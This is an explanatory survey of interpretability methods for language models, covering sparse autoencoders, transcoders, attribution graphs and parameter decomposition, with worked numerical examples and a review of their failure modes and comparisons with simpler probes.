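*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

The encoder first uses each row of the matrix *U* to measure how strongly one latent, a candidate feature, is present in the activation *h*. The bias *b* sets how high this measurement must be for the latent to become active, and the list *z* holds the resulting strengths. The decoder then multiplies each strength *z*ᵢ by that latent's direction *D*ᵢ, a column of the matrix *D*, and adds the results and a constant offset *c* to produce the reconstruction *ĥ*.

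Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ‖*D*ᵢ‖

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on the strengths of the latents, and λ again sets how heavy it is. It includes the length of each direction, ‖*D*ᵢ‖, because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

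Suppose a layer has three neurons and the dictionary has four latents, each with a direction of length 1. Let the activation be *h* = (2.76, 0.88, 0.05), every encoder bias be −0.1, and *c* be zero.

| Latent | Encoder row | Direction | Row · *h* | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, −0.75, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2.10 | 2 |
| Food | (0, 1.25, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.10 | 1 |
| Sport | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.05 | 0 |
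| Code | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.49 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 0.8, 0), so the activation splits into two dictionary directions and a residual:

(2.76, 0.88, 0.05) = 2 × French + 1 × Food + (0.16, 0.08, 0.05)

The directions for French and food overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. The encoder row for French has a negative second entry that cancels the contribution from food, so the encoder and decoder need separate weights.

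With biases of zero, the same autoencoder would have rebuilt this activation exactly, using strengths of 2.10, 1.10 and 0.05. Its loss would be 3.25λ, compared with 0.0345 + 3λ for the version with a residual. If λ is 0.2, the losses are 0.65 and 0.6345, so the version with a residual has the lower loss. The penalty thus removes the weak third latent but also lowers the other two strengths below their true values.

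Several later designs try to avoid this shrinkage or control sparsity more directly. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first computation. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest readings. Latents can also die, meaning they stop activating during training and never recover. In very wide dictionaries, up to 90% of latents can die. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations and kept the share of dead latents to 7% by training them to fit the remaining reconstruction error.

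The training loss gives most weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, but these may not be the ones that matter for the output. Another design therefore trains the autoencoder to preserve the network's output when the reconstruction *ĥ* replaces the original activations *h*. In one case, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents around a high-variance direction that barely affected the output after the first token, while a version trained on both the output and later activations used two.

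### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Until 2024 it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on commercial language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
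| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The last figure is the source of the twelve million features mentioned earlier. It is the number of latents active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens, so it depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

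The autoencoder doesn't label its latents, so researchers name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most. For many latents, these inputs had an obvious theme. One latent responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to brain science, to sarcasm, or to the same idea in several languages. Rarer concepts tended to get their own latent only in larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to deception, sycophancy and bias, and showed that manipulating them changed what the model wrote. They cautioned that a latent for lying shows that the model represents lies, but this doesn't mean the model tells them.

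Latents can also give shorter descriptions of a computation than neurons can. Marks and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes an activation at one place in the network, but not how the network computes the next activation from it. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The effect of one latent on another across the MLP depends on which neurons are active, so it varies with the input.

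A transcoder replaces the MLP with something easier to follow. It has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to a model of biological cells, gives the loss as

‖transcoder(*h*) − MLP(*h*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where ‖*z*‖₁ is the total strength of the latents. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes the result as a functional substitute, because the transcoder can take the MLP's place in the running model.

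The substitution makes it easy to calculate how one latent affects another. Suppose latent *i* in an early layer has strength *z*ᵢ and writes along the direction *D*ᵢ, and latent *j* in a later layer reads with the encoder row *u*ⱼ. The direct contribution of *i* to *j* is

*z*ᵢ × (*D*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ)

If *D*ᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and *u*ⱼ is (1, 0.5), the dot product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Latent *i* at a strength of 2 therefore adds 2 to the reading of the later latent *j*. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input. The formula covers only the direct path through the residual stream, and whether latent *j* becomes active also depends on the other contributions to its reading.

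### From cross-layer transcoders to a graph

If a feature persists through many layers, separate transcoders may each have to learn it. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 report from Anthropic, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In one example, the cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of seven latents with latents in the first layer.

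To explain the model's response to a prompt, the researchers build an attribution graph:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others.
2. They replace the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder and hold the recorded attention patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale activations.
3. For every token and layer, they add an error node containing whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
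4. They calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later latent and to the final token scores. Latents become the nodes of the graph, and contributions become its edges.
5. They remove the weak nodes and edges, then group latents with similar meanings.

The error nodes guarantee exact agreement in step 3, so this agreement is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. Because attention is held fixed, the method also doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another.

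Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their best-known example, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could reach "Austin" by reasoning through Texas or by associating the two cities, and the graph shows that it does both. In the reasoning path, the word "Dallas" activates latents for Dallas, which activate latents for Texas, while the word "capital" activates latents that promote the names of capital cities. The Texas and capital latents both feed into latents that promote "Austin", which raise that token's score. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is weaker.

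If the model gets from Dallas to Austin mainly through Texas, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and switched on California latents taken from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a direct association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced.

People made these groupings by hand, which is slow. *ADAG* (2026) used the Dallas question to test a fully automated version on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. One cluster in its graph is labeled "Dallas Texas", whereas the hand-made groupings keep the city and the state apart. Outside researchers can now make such graphs with software that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applied a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million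 latents to Google's Gemma-2-2B.

### Splitting the weights

A transcoder explains a substitute for the MLP, and the substitute may work differently from the original. Repairing the model itself requires changing its weights, which the transcoder's latents don't describe.

Overlapping feature directions also make it hard to work out how the weights connect latents. Suppose the weights make feature B drive a later feature with strength 5, while feature A has no effect on it. If A's direction overlaps B's by 0.1, reading the weights along A's direction gives an apparent connection of 0.5. Olah and colleagues showed in 2025 that such false connections can be as large as real ones.

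Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights directly. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they expect a single pattern of weights to implement it. Removing this pattern should change the output when the network needs the fact, but not otherwise.

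Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the full list of weights θ as a sum of components *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … and minimises three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- To calculate the minimality loss, the method estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output for a given input. It keeps only the most influential ones and measures how far the output moves from the original.
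- The simplicity loss penalises components that involve more layers, or more independent directions within a layer, than they need.

The method recovered one component per feature on the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, where the features are known. But every component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred components need a hundred times the memory. Researchers must also choose in advance how many components each input should use, and the method works only in a narrow range of settings.

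*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller pieces. Each piece, called a subcomponent, belongs to one weight matrix and consists of two vectors, the direction *V* that it reads and the direction *U* that it writes. Given an activation *h*, it computes *V* · *h* and adds that multiple of *U* to the output. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but one subcomponent needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so they can represent computations in superposition.

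The stochastic method also replaces the gradient estimates with a small auxiliary network that predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1, so it stays intact if *g* is 1 but may be removed, halved or left alone if *g* is 0. Besides the faithfulness loss, training minimises the total predicted importance and the change in the main network's output under these random multipliers. Penalising total importance stops the auxiliary network from rating every subcomponent as important.

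Random multipliers can catch errors that a simpler test would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, which might suggest that neither matters. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so the method has to mark both as important.

### Decomposing a language model

The first two methods had been tested mainly on toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model, although a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the multipliers that most damage the output. This is meant to prevent the method from creating a separate component for every training example. Such components could reproduce every answer when used one at a time without revealing anything about the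 network, but they would interfere badly with each other when the adversary switched several on.

VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to activations and back, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 were ever noticeably important, and an average token needed 205. In comparison runs, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight, whereas the number of live transcoder latents grew with the size of the dictionary. This suggests that VPD's count reflects the model more than the researchers' settings.

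Researchers can also build attribution graphs from subcomponents. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. The graph for this prediction has 158 subcomponents, most of which deal with closing brackets and similar marks. Attention in the second and third layers carries information from the opening bracket to the position of "v", and two subcomponents in later MLPs contribute most to the prediction.

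Removing parts of the graph from the model showed what they do:

| What the researchers removed | Probability of a closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Second-layer attention outputs at "v" | 0.015 |
| Third-layer attention outputs at "v" | 0.02 |
| The two main MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |

Without the third-layer outputs, the probability of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a bracket but no longer distinguished which kind was needed. In the weight-sparse model of Gao and colleagues, the circuit for closing a quotation mark had only 12 nodes. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast gives some idea of how much more is involved when training does not limit the connections. A graph of 14 subcomponents could also produce the right bracket, but only with the other subcomponents switched off. The prediction failed once an adversary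 could partly restore them.

### Editing one component

A decomposition of the weights should let people change a model's behaviour by hand, and Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. In one of these, they kept the reading direction and replaced the writing direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". As intended, the edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

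The researchers compared this manual edit with fine-tuning, which adjusts weights using examples. Fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between making the intended change and leaving other predictions alone. With only ten examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but did worse on text in general. Fine-tuning also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the chosen subcomponent to select the training examples. They acknowledge picking a task with unusually tidy subcomponents.

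*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extended parameter decomposition to larger models by combining it with a sparse autoencoder. The method, ASPD, pairs each weight component with one latent, and the component is active only when that latent is. Training compares the components' combined output with the weight matrix's output, so gradients don't have to pass back through the rest of the network.

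Researchers tested one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For Qwen-3-8B, they also removed components from the weights to change a chosen feature, and measured how well the effect stayed confined to that feature compared with removing random components.

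| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B | Precision of edits in Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% | 6.7 times random |
| Transcoder-style decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% | 2.5 times random |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% | 0.9 times random |

VPD performed close to chance on the two larger models, but Cao and colleagues applied it to single matrices, while its inventors had decomposed a whole model. ASPD also drops VPD's requirements that the components add up to the original weights and be removable in any combination.

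Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked at the task with Mary and John. Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads involved. Within those heads, ASPD found components that detect repeated names and pass the result to a later head, which helps the model avoid repeating "John". Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the later head's attention to the repeated name.

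### A ladder of claims

These results all provide evidence about features, but some support stronger claims than others. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of strength, illustrated here with the feature "this text is French".

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation contains some information about whether the text is French. | Using the activation improves a prediction. |
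| 2. Accessibility | A given type of reader can recover the feature accurately. | The reader's error stays below a stated limit. |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the direction the network uses for French. | The recovered direction matches the true one, apart from its scale and sign. |
| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can stand in for the activation. | The network behaves the same after the swap. |
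| 5. Causal deployment | The network uses the feature to produce a behaviour in the way claimed. | Changing the feature changes the behaviour through that path. |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account explains the computation. | It correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. |

A probe alone reaches level 1 or 2, but not level 3, because a reading vector need not match the feature direction. Interventions can take a probe's direction to level 5, as Makelov and colleagues showed for one task.

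Sparse autoencoders are meant to reach level 3. Researchers can check whether they do on artificial data, where the true directions are known, but in a language model they have no known directions to compare the dictionary with. The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet are evidence at level 5 for particular latents, even though nobody has established level 3 for them. The levels therefore don't have to be established in order, and a direction can be useful for changing a model without being one of the units the model computes with.

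Transcoders are designed to replace part of the network, so their target is level 4. The California experiment adds level 5 evidence for one path on one prompt. It also partly meets level 6, because the researchers built the graph first and then tested a change it was not built to reproduce. A general claim at level 6 would need many such predictions, on prompts chosen before anyone knew whether the predictions would hold.

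Parameter decomposition aims directly for level 6, but most of its evidence is at lower levels. The emoticon edit and the removal of the attention components in GPT-2 small are both at level 5. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their graphs show how strongly one part influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's answer from the graph alone.

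## What do the recovered descriptions miss or get wrong?

A dictionary or an attribution graph can omit part of what a network computes and can also include units the network does not use. The omissions are easier to measure because researchers can subtract a reconstruction from the original activation and examine the residual.

In the three-neuron example from the previous section, the residual came from two lowered strengths and a weak latent that the autoencoder had switched off. A language model's residual can't be divided as precisely because nobody knows the true strengths.

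### Three measures of what is missing

Researchers call the unexplained part of a model "dark matter", but they use the phrase for three different quantities, which Shi and colleagues separate.

| What researchers measured | Model | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations that the dictionary does not explain | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | up to 35% |
| Influence in attribution graphs that passes through error nodes | a research model with 18 layers | 39% |
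| Prompts whose attribution graph gave no satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about three quarters |

These are shares of different totals in different models, so they can't be meaningfully added or converted into one another. For example, suppose an activation has a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and later layers use only the second. A dictionary that reproduces the first direction perfectly but omits the second would explain 99% of the variance without explaining any of the model's behaviour.

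The 39% figure comes from a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents. Its replacement score, the share of influence that travels from input to output without passing through an error node, was 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of latents, scored 0.37. The two were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, on the completeness score, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit when only some of a node's input comes from latents.

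Path length explains most of the difference. The average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If each step avoids an error node about as often as the completeness score suggests, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7, or 0.40, for the separate ones. These figures are close to the reported scores, so the cross-layer transcoder does better mainly because its explanations are shorter. The model itself may take more steps. Neither score covers attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

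Lindsey and colleagues personally judged the insight satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that this share was difficult to quantify precisely.

### Whether larger dictionaries would help

Some of the missing variance belongs to rare features that a larger dictionary would include. To estimate how much would remain, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared public dictionaries of different sizes for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. For layer 20 they fitted the curve

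unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708/*W*^0.317

where *W* is the number of latents. The curve gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. Making the dictionary 64 times larger again would bring the share down only to 19.5%, and no size would bring it below 18.6%. This floor is an extrapolation from one method and one layer, and another method might get below it.

Engels and colleagues then tested how much of the residual a linear map could predict from the activation. If a dictionary ignores a direction completely, the residual along that direction equals the activation along it, so a linear map predicts it perfectly. Mistakes in the encoder's on-off decisions are harder to predict. Adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction reduced the unexplained share to about 12% for dictionaries of every size. With a million latents, a linear map can therefore predict about 10 of the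 22 missing percentage points.

Engels and colleagues suspect that the predictable part contains features the dictionary has not learned and dense structure that a sparse dictionary cannot capture. They attribute the rest mostly to errors that the autoencoder introduces. To test this, they trained new autoencoders on each part. The new autoencoders left 54% of the predictable part and 59% of the rest unexplained, and latents from the predictable part scored about five points higher on interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

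Using a search instead of the encoder to choose the latents for each activation, while keeping the dictionary fixed, reduced the total unexplained share by 3–5% but hardly changed the 12%. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. In some other layers, however, the unpredictable part shrank slightly as the dictionaries grew.

The OpenAI researchers who trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 also needed a constant term in their error curve, and suggested that activations contain something like noise. In a comparison with pure random noise, reported by Shi and colleagues, the fitted exponents imply that doubling the number of latents reduces the error by about 3% on noise, compared with 16% on GPT-2's activations. Larger dictionaries would therefore do little to reduce the error from a noisy component. This is consistent with the constant term,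 but it doesn't prove that such a component exists.

The residual seems to contain more than noise, since removing noise should do little harm. In experiments by Engels and colleagues, both parts of the residual affected the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. Marks and colleagues likewise found that their circuits for language models worked much worse without the error terms in the residual stream.

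### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

A dictionary can also reproduce activations fairly well with the wrong directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from known directions. They combined 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

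When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, counting any cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

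Real features are correlated, unlike these artificial ones, so the percentages don't apply to language models. But a researcher who knew only that a dictionary explained 71% of the variance couldn't have known whether it had found 43% of the features or 7%.

Sparsity can favour false features, although it is meant to pick out the true ones from the many dictionaries that fit equally well. Suppose a network represents "red" and "circle" as perpendicular directions of length 1. If a dictionary has a separate latent for each, a red circle activates both at strength 1, giving a sparsity penalty of 2. A single "red circle" latent, pointing halfway between the two directions, reproduces the same activation at strength 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41. With four colours and four shapes, training can replace eight reusable parts with sixteen combinations, so that the dictionary shows a local code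 where the network has a compositional one.

Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 autoencoder. The second autoencoder's 2,304 latents explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four for each direction. Many of the original latents may therefore be combinations of simpler ones, though nobody tested whether GPT-2 computes with the simpler ones.

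### Splitting and absorption

Enlarging a dictionary often splits its latents. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, give the example of a latent for scientists that becomes separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. If the network also distinguishes between these scientists, the split adds useful detail, and the size of the dictionary sets how fine that detail is.

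But training can favour splitting a feature across several latents even when there is no finer detail to find. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) made artificial data with exactly two features. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

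They saw something similar in GPT-2 small, on the earlier sentences about Mary and John. Which name appears first is a yes-or-no property, but it was split among at least ten latents, each active on a small group of prompts with no obvious common theme. In one attention head, a stronger feature also hid a weaker one. The autoencoders found latents for the names that should complete the sentence but few for the repeated names, although the model used both. When the researchers weakened the features for the completing names in the activations, the autoencoders found more features for the repeated names.

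In absorption, a specific latent activates instead of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to the activation for any word that begins with S, and also adds (0, 1) for the word "short".

| Word | Activation | Correct dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | (1, 0) | "begins with S" at 1 | "begins with S" at 1 |
| short | (1, 1) | "begins with S" at 1 and "short" at 1 | "short" at 1.41 |

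Both dictionaries reproduce both activations exactly. After absorption, the latent for "short" points along (0.71, 0.71), so it covers the first letter as well as the word. The general latent stays inactive for "short", and the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. Absorption occurs here even though the two features have perpendicular directions, so it does not require superposition.

Shi and colleagues describe a real case that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. One latent tracked words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". Removing a different latent, specific to that word, lowered the correct letter's score by more than 6 relative to the other letters. Removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. A researcher who examined only the inputs that activate the general latent would miss the error, because "short" is not among them.

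Average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with larger and sparser dictionaries. But the tests cover only first letters and rely on thresholds the researchers set by hand. Small dictionaries tend to merge correlated features into one latent, which is a different problem.

### Different results from different starting weights

If a latent is a real unit of the network, dictionaries trained from different starting weights should all contain it. Leask and colleagues trained two such dictionaries, each with 3,072 latents, and found that 94% of the latents in one had a match in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

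In a 2026 study, which Shi and colleagues summarise, Gerasimov and colleagues examined the latents that fail to reappear from one run to the next. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reproduce the activations and the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run.

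In the earlier rotation example, two training runs can find the same plane but choose different axes within it. Only the plane as a whole is a property of the network, so a name for one of those axes describes the result of a single run.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Brzozowski and Chung traced the reported stability of one kind of dictionary to its starting weights, which were identical in every run. When they varied the starting weights, it was no more stable than other kinds.

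### Convincing descriptions of random directions

People can find a pattern in the inputs that activate a direction even when the direction is random. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences with the highest values along individual neurons of BERT, an early Google language model, and along random directions. They asked people to look for patterns in each set.

| Source of the sentences | Sets in which people found a pattern |
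|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% |
| 33 random directions | 82% |
| 29 random sets of sentences | 14% |

The low figure for random sentences shows that people were not imagining patterns everywhere. Shi and colleagues note that BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction may have something in common. One neuron received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text. Testing a description on a new collection can show whether it still holds, but not whether the network uses the direction.

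Korznikov and colleagues ran a related check on sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. They trained control versions in which some parts had to stay at or near their random starting values, then compared these with ordinary autoencoders on standard tests:

- For automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will. Control autoencoders scored 0.87 and ordinary ones 0.90.
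- For causal editing, researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The controls scored 0.73 and the ordinary autoencoders 0.72.

The closest matches came from controls whose dictionary directions could move, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start. These controls could still learn a good deal about the features. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. A purely random direction in this 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

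When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in one design the explained variance fell from 85% to 58%. The encoder still learned when to activate each direction, so even this control was only partly random. At the two other places researchers tested editing, the ordinary and control autoencoders both scored about 0.5, so those results are not very informative.

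Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt some of the tests. Shi and colleagues compared 35 trained dictionaries with an ideal one built from the true features of artificial data. On one test of how well latents separate concepts, 11 of the trained dictionaries ranked above the ideal one.

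### Evidence that dictionaries learn something

In a more demanding test, Makelov and colleagues used the sentences about Mary and John to measure how many latents a researcher must change to edit one attribute, such as the name that completes the sentence. Two changes were enough with the directions from labelled prompts described earlier. Autoencoders trained on these sentences needed more changes and gave less control, but they performed much better than versions with frozen random directions, so training had found directions that mattered for the task.

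Autoencoders trained on general web text, however, did no better than the frozen versions, and often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect. *SAGE* (2024) reports that on the same task, even 16 changes did not significantly affect the model's predictions for some attributes. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their autoencoders exhaustively, so better-tuned ones might do well. But the favourable result applies to autoencoders trained on one narrow task, while most large dictionaries are trained on general text.

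Board games offer a cleaner test because researchers know the position of every piece. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a network that had learned from records of chess games. Shi and colleagues report that the best of these dictionaries scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights. Ordinary probes scored 0.98. The dictionaries captured real information about the board but missed some of what the activations contained.

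A latent may fail to become active when its feature is present, even if its direction is correct. In an artificial test by Bal in 2026, the directions of 22 latents closely matched true features. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of these latents never became active when their feature was present, and in a degraded dictionary as many as 17 never did.

### Readable information that the network does not use

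Some information can be read from an activation only because it is a by-product of other computation. Let *a* be 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if the text is about food and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron's random starting weights make it compute ReLU(0.8*a* − 0.5*b*).

| *a* | *b* | Neuron's output | 0.8*a* − output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
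| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The last column is nonzero only for French texts about food. If *a* is also readable elsewhere in the activation, a linear probe can double that column and recover "French and about food" exactly, even though the network is untrained. Any two weights with opposite signs would work, and about half of random pairs have them. Hänni and colleagues proved that wide enough random layers do this for every pair of sparse features at once.

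A probe for a combination of features may succeed on any network that represents the features separately. To test whether the network uses the combination, an intervention must change the combination without changing the individual features.

### Features that form circles and curves

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction, but some features seem to need several. One example is the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, which appears in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Each day forward is a turn of 360/7, or about 51 degrees, so a model could work out that four days after Friday is Tuesday by making four such turns.

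A sparse dictionary would probably describe this circle badly. Two perpendicular axes can locate any point on it, but most points require both, at a total penalty of up to 1.41. With seven latents, one for each day, only one is active at a time, at a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore favours seven separate latents, which don't show that the days form a circle or that rotating it moves from one day to another.

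In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of an activation with the same part from another prompt had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. This shows that the circle carries the relevant information, but the models may not compute their answers by rotating it. GPT-2 small also has clear circles, yet it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. A circle of months could also arise when a network compresses twelve correlated features into fewer dimensions, in which case each month might still be a separate feature.

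Other features follow curves. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bhalla and colleagues in which dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B covered such curves with many latents, each responding to a short stretch. Most dictionaries represented years with some latents for the decade and others for the last digit. The researchers could group the latents for colours, days and temperatures by which ones were active together, but not by comparing their directions. A label can therefore describe an individual latent accurately without revealing the larger structure, which is visible only in the whole group.

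### Comparisons with simpler methods

A dictionary could be useful without describing the network faithfully, but simpler methods have usually worked better for detecting or controlling a concept chosen in advance. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested detection of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Sparse autoencoders did worse than both linear probes and the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. For the smaller model, the researchers had to use a dictionary trained on an earlier version, which may have worsened the dictionary's results.

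The researchers also compared ways of steering a model towards a concept. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the instructions and for expressing the concept. They combined these with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 1 but an ordinary average of 1.5. Asking the model to include the concept scored highest on average, at 0.894, and the dictionaries were not competitive.

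Labelled examples give a probe an advantage, so dictionaries might do better when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes built on dictionary latents did better on some datasets, but logistic regression on the original activations did better on average in all four conditions. Adding the dictionary probes to a collection of ordinary ones did not consistently help.

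Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders contains more than 400 dictionaries and took more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. In March 2025, the company's interpretability team reported that dictionary probes were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests, especially unfamiliar kinds, and said it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Google DeepMind remained interested in related methods, and its researchers worked with four other organisations to reproduce and extend the results on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

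Those who still value dictionaries reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. A dictionary can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas someone must name a concept before training a probe for it. Makelov and colleagues provide a modest example. Their autoencoders trained on general text were poor at controlling GPT-2 small, but many of the latents had clear meanings that matched earlier findings about each attention head. The latents also suggested several details of the mechanism that the earlier work had not reported.

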